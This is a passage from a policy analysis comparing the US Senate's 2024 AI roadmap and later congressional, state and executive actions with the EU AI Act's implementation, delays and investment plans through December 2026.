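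They had a point. Reason credited the senators with imposing no new constraints on AI, but four senators cannot impose constraints by publishing a report. A closer European equivalent would be the white paper on AI that the Commission published in February 2020, more than a year before it proposed the Act. A comparison of the two regulatory systems would also have to include the American laws, agency actions and executive orders already in force. Nover suggested that, because Congress was taking such a soft line, Biden might be "the AI regulator in chief".

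The roadmap was also poor evidence of what Congress would do next. Danny Hague of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Nover that he did not necessarily see it as a sign of a hands-off policy. He said the senators probably knew that time was short, and that regulatory agencies and committees were already in place to act. Omaar's claim that Congress had learned from Europe relied on a more confident interpretation of what Congress intended.

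Comparing progress was fairer, because Schumer had promised in June 2023 to work for comprehensive legislation within months. Givens and Lazzaro could reasonably ask why Europe had a law when he had produced only a roadmap. Critics could make the same complaint without mentioning Europe. Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), from a group concerned with catastrophic risks, quoted Schumer's statement that the approach "must be fast-moving" and noted that a year of listening had not produced a draft bill. The group had written its own, which would create a federal office to gather information about dangerous capabilities.

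### Critics who left Europe out

Most of the debate was similarly domestic. Of the 20 statements that Miller and Hendrix collected, only those by Omaar, Givens and Hickok mention the EU. Advocacy groups supplied most of the 20, and Frazier called the survey "helpful, albeit incomplete", so the count doesn't measure opinion in general. It does show that people could attack or praise the roadmap at length without mentioning the EU.

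Alondra Nelson compared the roadmap with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on matters such as privacy, discrimination and access to a human alternative. She had led work on the Blueprint at the White House in 2022. She thought the senators' closed-door process had removed corporate accountability and the protection of rights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint, criticized the senators for not building on it or on the executive order that followed, and wondered whether they had used ChatGPT. Like the roadmap, the Blueprint was not binding, and both critics were asking for better principles as well as for law.

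Civil rights groups sought protection against discrimination. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, including two in the appendix. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union described tenant-screening software that assigns applicants the criminal or eviction records of people with similar names, an error that most affects Black and Latino applicants. He asked for notice when AI is used in a decision, mandatory audits, and the withdrawal of systems whose harms cannot be fixed. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommended his organisation's model bill, which includes testing before and after deployment and a right to an explanation.

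The absence of European law from these statements is more striking because that law included versions of several of the demands. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), Access Now, an international digital rights group, was among the organisations that defended fundamental rights in the European debate, and the final Act banned several practices that the Commission's proposal had not, including some emotion recognition. Yet Willmary Escoto, the group's US policy counsel, did not mention the Act when she complained that the senators' framework lacked the "necessary teeth". Perhaps advocates addressing Congress expected American precedents to carry more weight.

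Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who led the AI Now Institute, thought the roadmap's main fault was its lack of enforceable law. They called the forums "a stalling tactic" and wanted companies to be required to show that products were safe before releasing them. That resembles Europe's conformity assessment, though they did not cite it and might have wanted a stricter check than a company's assessment of itself. They also feared that the $32 billion would strengthen the companies that already controlled AI infrastructure. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, shared that fear and criticised the senators for not mentioning market concentration.

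Supporters often had an American alternative in mind too. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased that the roadmap did not call for a "one-size-fits-all federal agency". The American Enterprise Institute's *Charting a Bipartisan Course* (2024) praised the senators for not endorsing research pauses or complex licensing systems, and did not mention Europe. News reports that made foreign comparisons did not always choose Europe. Bloomberg's *Schumer’s AI Plan Urges Billions in Spending to Challenge China* (2024) made China the point of comparison.

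Commentators disagreed about whether the senators had taken extreme risks too seriously. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, liked the plans for training workers and measuring AI's economic effects. But he objected to provisions aimed at "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", naming the new export controls and the possible secrecy regime modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. Juan Londoño, who also favours free markets, praised the senators in *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer’s AI Roadmap* (2024) for moving away from talk of existential risk. Roll Call noted that the senators never mentioned extinction, a year after 350 researchers, executives and engineers had called preventing it a global priority.

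Mittelsteadt was judging the proposals and Londoño mostly the tone, and on those terms both were right.

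## What each side did after May 2024

Congress did not provide the funding that the senators had put first. Federal agencies spent about $3.1 billion on non-defense AI research and development in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024, and an estimated $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. President Trump requested about $2.2 billion for fiscal 2026. These totals come from the agency figures in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House report to Congress, excluding those for the Defense Department and its research agency, DARPA.

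Spending fell further behind the national security commission's doubling schedule each year.

| Fiscal year | Commission's schedule | Non-defense AI research | Share of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion (actual) | 39% |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimated) | 21% |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (requested) | 7% |

The think tank SCSP (2024), which grew out of the commission, complained in September 2024 that federal research funding had "stagnated" and that Congress had underfunded the CHIPS and Science Act.

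The comparison is slightly unfair to the United States, because the senators wanted the $32 billion for more than research. These figures leave out items such as money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency. Trump's 2026 budget proposed an extra $122 million for the bureau, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). But sums of that size make little difference to a shortfall of more than $28 billion.

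The same budget proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by $4.9 billion, to $3.9 billion. In the detailed figures, the foundation's funding for AI research would have fallen from about $890 million to $517 million, although Axios reported that the administration wanted Congress to keep its funding for AI and quantum technology at current levels. AI research funding at the National Institutes of Health would have fallen from $1.26 billion to $748 million, and non-defense AI research funding overall by about a third. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* put the proposed cut to all federal research, including defense, at 6%.

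NITRD attributes part of the drop to agencies' tendency to spend more on high-priority computing research than they request. Congress also rejected most of the cut to the National Science Foundation in January 2026, so actual AI spending that year was probably higher than the request. Reaching $32 billion would have required nearly fifteen times the requested amount. For fiscal 2027, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers while proposing to cut non-defense research by 10% (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*).

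### One law and many bills

The CREATE AI Act should have been one of the easier items on the senators' list. It would give the National AI Research Resource a permanent legal basis, and three of the four senators behind the roadmap had sponsored the first version in July 2023. Senators reintroduced it in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. The House version relies on donations from federal agencies and companies instead of new appropriations, which makes it easier to vote for but removes much of what the roadmap proposed. By June 2026 it had passed the full House Science Committee but had not become law, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). Meanwhile, researchers have used a pilot version, which the National Science Foundation kept running after Trump revoked the Biden order behind it, as FedScoop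 reported.

Congress did act on intimate deepfakes. Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It was the only enacted law in the January edition of the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe. The senators had supported considering such legislation, but the bill had its own sponsors and might well have passed without the roadmap.

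Congress did not pass the comprehensive privacy law that the senators had supported. It also did not ban social scoring or decide when developers must test frontier models before release. From 2025, much of its debate on AI regulation was about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI at all.

### The states and preemption

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act on 17 May 2024, two days after the roadmap came out. It was the closest American counterpart to the EU's high-risk rules, with duties for both developers and users of AI systems that help make important decisions about people. The act never took effect. Polis signed a lighter replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start, and the new law applies from 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024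 law* (2026), Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 law, called it "pretty aggressive" and said he had been "a little bit ahead" of his time. The new law lets people correct wrong data about themselves and, in some cases, ask for a human to review a decision. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that it exempts many of the industries likely to use such systems and does not let individuals sue.

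Three other states passed laws regulating the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois passed a similar law that takes effect the same month and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

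Republican leaders in Congress wanted to stop this. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Polis was one of the few prominent Democrats who supported it, and 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed it, according to EPIC. By November Republicans were "again shopping language" to block state enforcement (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

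When that attempt also stalled, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept such laws. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so full preemption still required a court ruling or an act of Congress.

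The next federal proposals offered regulation in exchange for preemption of state laws. On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend some state AI laws for three years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would give frontier developers duties on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers, and create a system of independent verification organisations. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override all three state laws on frontier developers. The draft would also write into law the federal AI testing centre, CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute that the senators had wanted to fund. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought the draft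 did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the package as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as a "national, risk-based framework". The wording is notable because Obernolte had complained in 2023 that Europe's risk-based law amounted to a permission slip from the government, although his bill covers only advanced models and the AI Act covers far more. *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees the same day.

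In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report. The AI Act has no approval step for general-purpose models, so the Senate draft could prove stricter on this point than the European law, which American politicians had called excessive for three years.

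None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January will lapse when the new Congress convenes. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Schumer for majority leader. AI has become an issue in their contest. On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both men that the Senate "is acting too slowly". He proposed a select committee on AI, asked the next leader to have a plan for regulation on the first day, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable versions of themselves (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

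Van Hollen replied with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks their products create. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reported that he wants "enforceable guardrails today" and a longer-term framework later. He would still rely partly on the existing committees, alongside a new joint one. Senate Democrats had not agreed on a method when the Associated Press published *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

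Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the secrecy of the Insight Forums a "consequential mistake" by Schumer, whose commitment to bipartisan legislation they had supported. Open hearings would have let more people see and dispute the evidence. It is less clear that they would have produced a law, since Congress debated privacy in public for years and failed to pass one on that subject too.

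### The AI Act takes effect, in part

The EU began applying its law on schedule. The eight original bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the duties for makers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. On 2 August 2026, most of the remaining provisions started to apply, and the Commission gained the power to fine those makers. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot from that date. According to Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, banks still had to prepare for this duty while they welcomed the delay for high-risk systems.

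The EU delayed the high-risk rules, the most demanding part of the Act for ordinary companies. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and a year later to AI in regulated products. In mid-2026 the Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. For now, a European job applicant rejected by a ranking program has to rely on older discrimination and data protection law. Colorado's replacement law will apply eleven months before the EU's hiring rules do.

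The official reasons for the delay were that the technical standards were late and that national governments had been slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act. The Act sets general requirements, such as accuracy and good data, and leaves the technical detail to European standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. The Commission asked the standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and they missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one that August. European Parliament Research reports that they published the first, on quality management, only in October 2026, with the rest still in development. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet the requirements without knowing exactly what would satisfy them.

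There were political reasons too. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, describes them in *EU AI Act implementation*, an article for the European research project ALFIE. Arba Kokalari, a member of the European Parliament who championed the Omnibus, presented it as a way to cut bureaucracy and help startups. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was holding back AI in industry. Large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time. Some civil society groups saw the result as a retreat from rights they had fought for.

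The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo criticizes the changes from the opposite position, because she thinks the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU only gave itself more time. That fairly describes what happened to the main requirements for hiring software, which companies will still have to meet, but sixteen months later than planned.

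That verdict is too harsh for the Omnibus as a whole. According to ALFIE, the amendments reduce high-risk requirements where product safety law already gives equivalent protection, and AI used only for convenience or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Small companies can submit simpler documentation. Under strict conditions, providers may process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, which is hard to detect without knowing who belongs to which group. The Commission's AI Office also gained more power over general-purpose models. These are real changes, but Raposo's main objection still applies because the amendments keep the list of high-risk uses and the duties attached to it.

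The Omnibus also made the EU Act stricter in one respect. It banned "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, the ninth ban on the European Commission's list. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers the tool itself. The Take It Down Act, passed a year and a half earlier, punishes the person who publishes an intimate deepfake and requires the platform to remove it. An American who makes such an image but never shares or threatens to share it may therefore fall outside that Act, while in Europe the app's provider could be in breach.

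### European money

Europe also announced large investments. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, presented InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. Private companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the EU was to add €50 billion. The plan included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission said its first contributions would come from existing EU programmes, so part of the total was money the EU had already budgeted. The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which aims to get industry and public services to use AI, also drew its roughly €1 billion from existing programmes.

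The firmer commitments were much smaller. Between December 2024 and October 2025, the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, selected 19 sites for AI Factories, which the EU and national governments backed with a total of roughly €2.5 billion. In January 2026 the Council changed EuroHPC's rules so that it could support gigafactories as well. This gave the larger plan the legal basis it needed before anyone could build, but did not itself provide the €20 billion.

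Ronan Murphy had advised Europe in 2024 to invest more like America, and the announcements at least moved in that direction. Europe's plans have the same weakness as the roadmap's $32 billion, because a large round number came before the budget that was supposed to support it. The EU did make some progress in turning its number into a budget.

### The gap in December 2026

The gap in public spending between the United States and the EU has narrowed a little, mainly because the United States never made the proposed increase. The two sides' figures can't be compared exactly, since the American ones cover a year of research and the European ones cover several years of computing infrastructure. But a federal budget of $32 billion a year would have been far larger than anything the EU has committed, and the United States still spends only about a tenth of that. In private investment, the United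 States was far ahead before either government made its plans.

The gap in binding AI rules between the EU and Congress has widened since May 2024, when neither had an AI law in effect. The EU now enforces its bans and its duties for general-purpose models, though it has postponed the high-risk rules, while Congress has passed one narrow law on intimate images. State laws reduce the gap, especially for frontier developers, whose duties in California resemble those in Europe. The federal drafts of 2026 could override these state laws if enacted.
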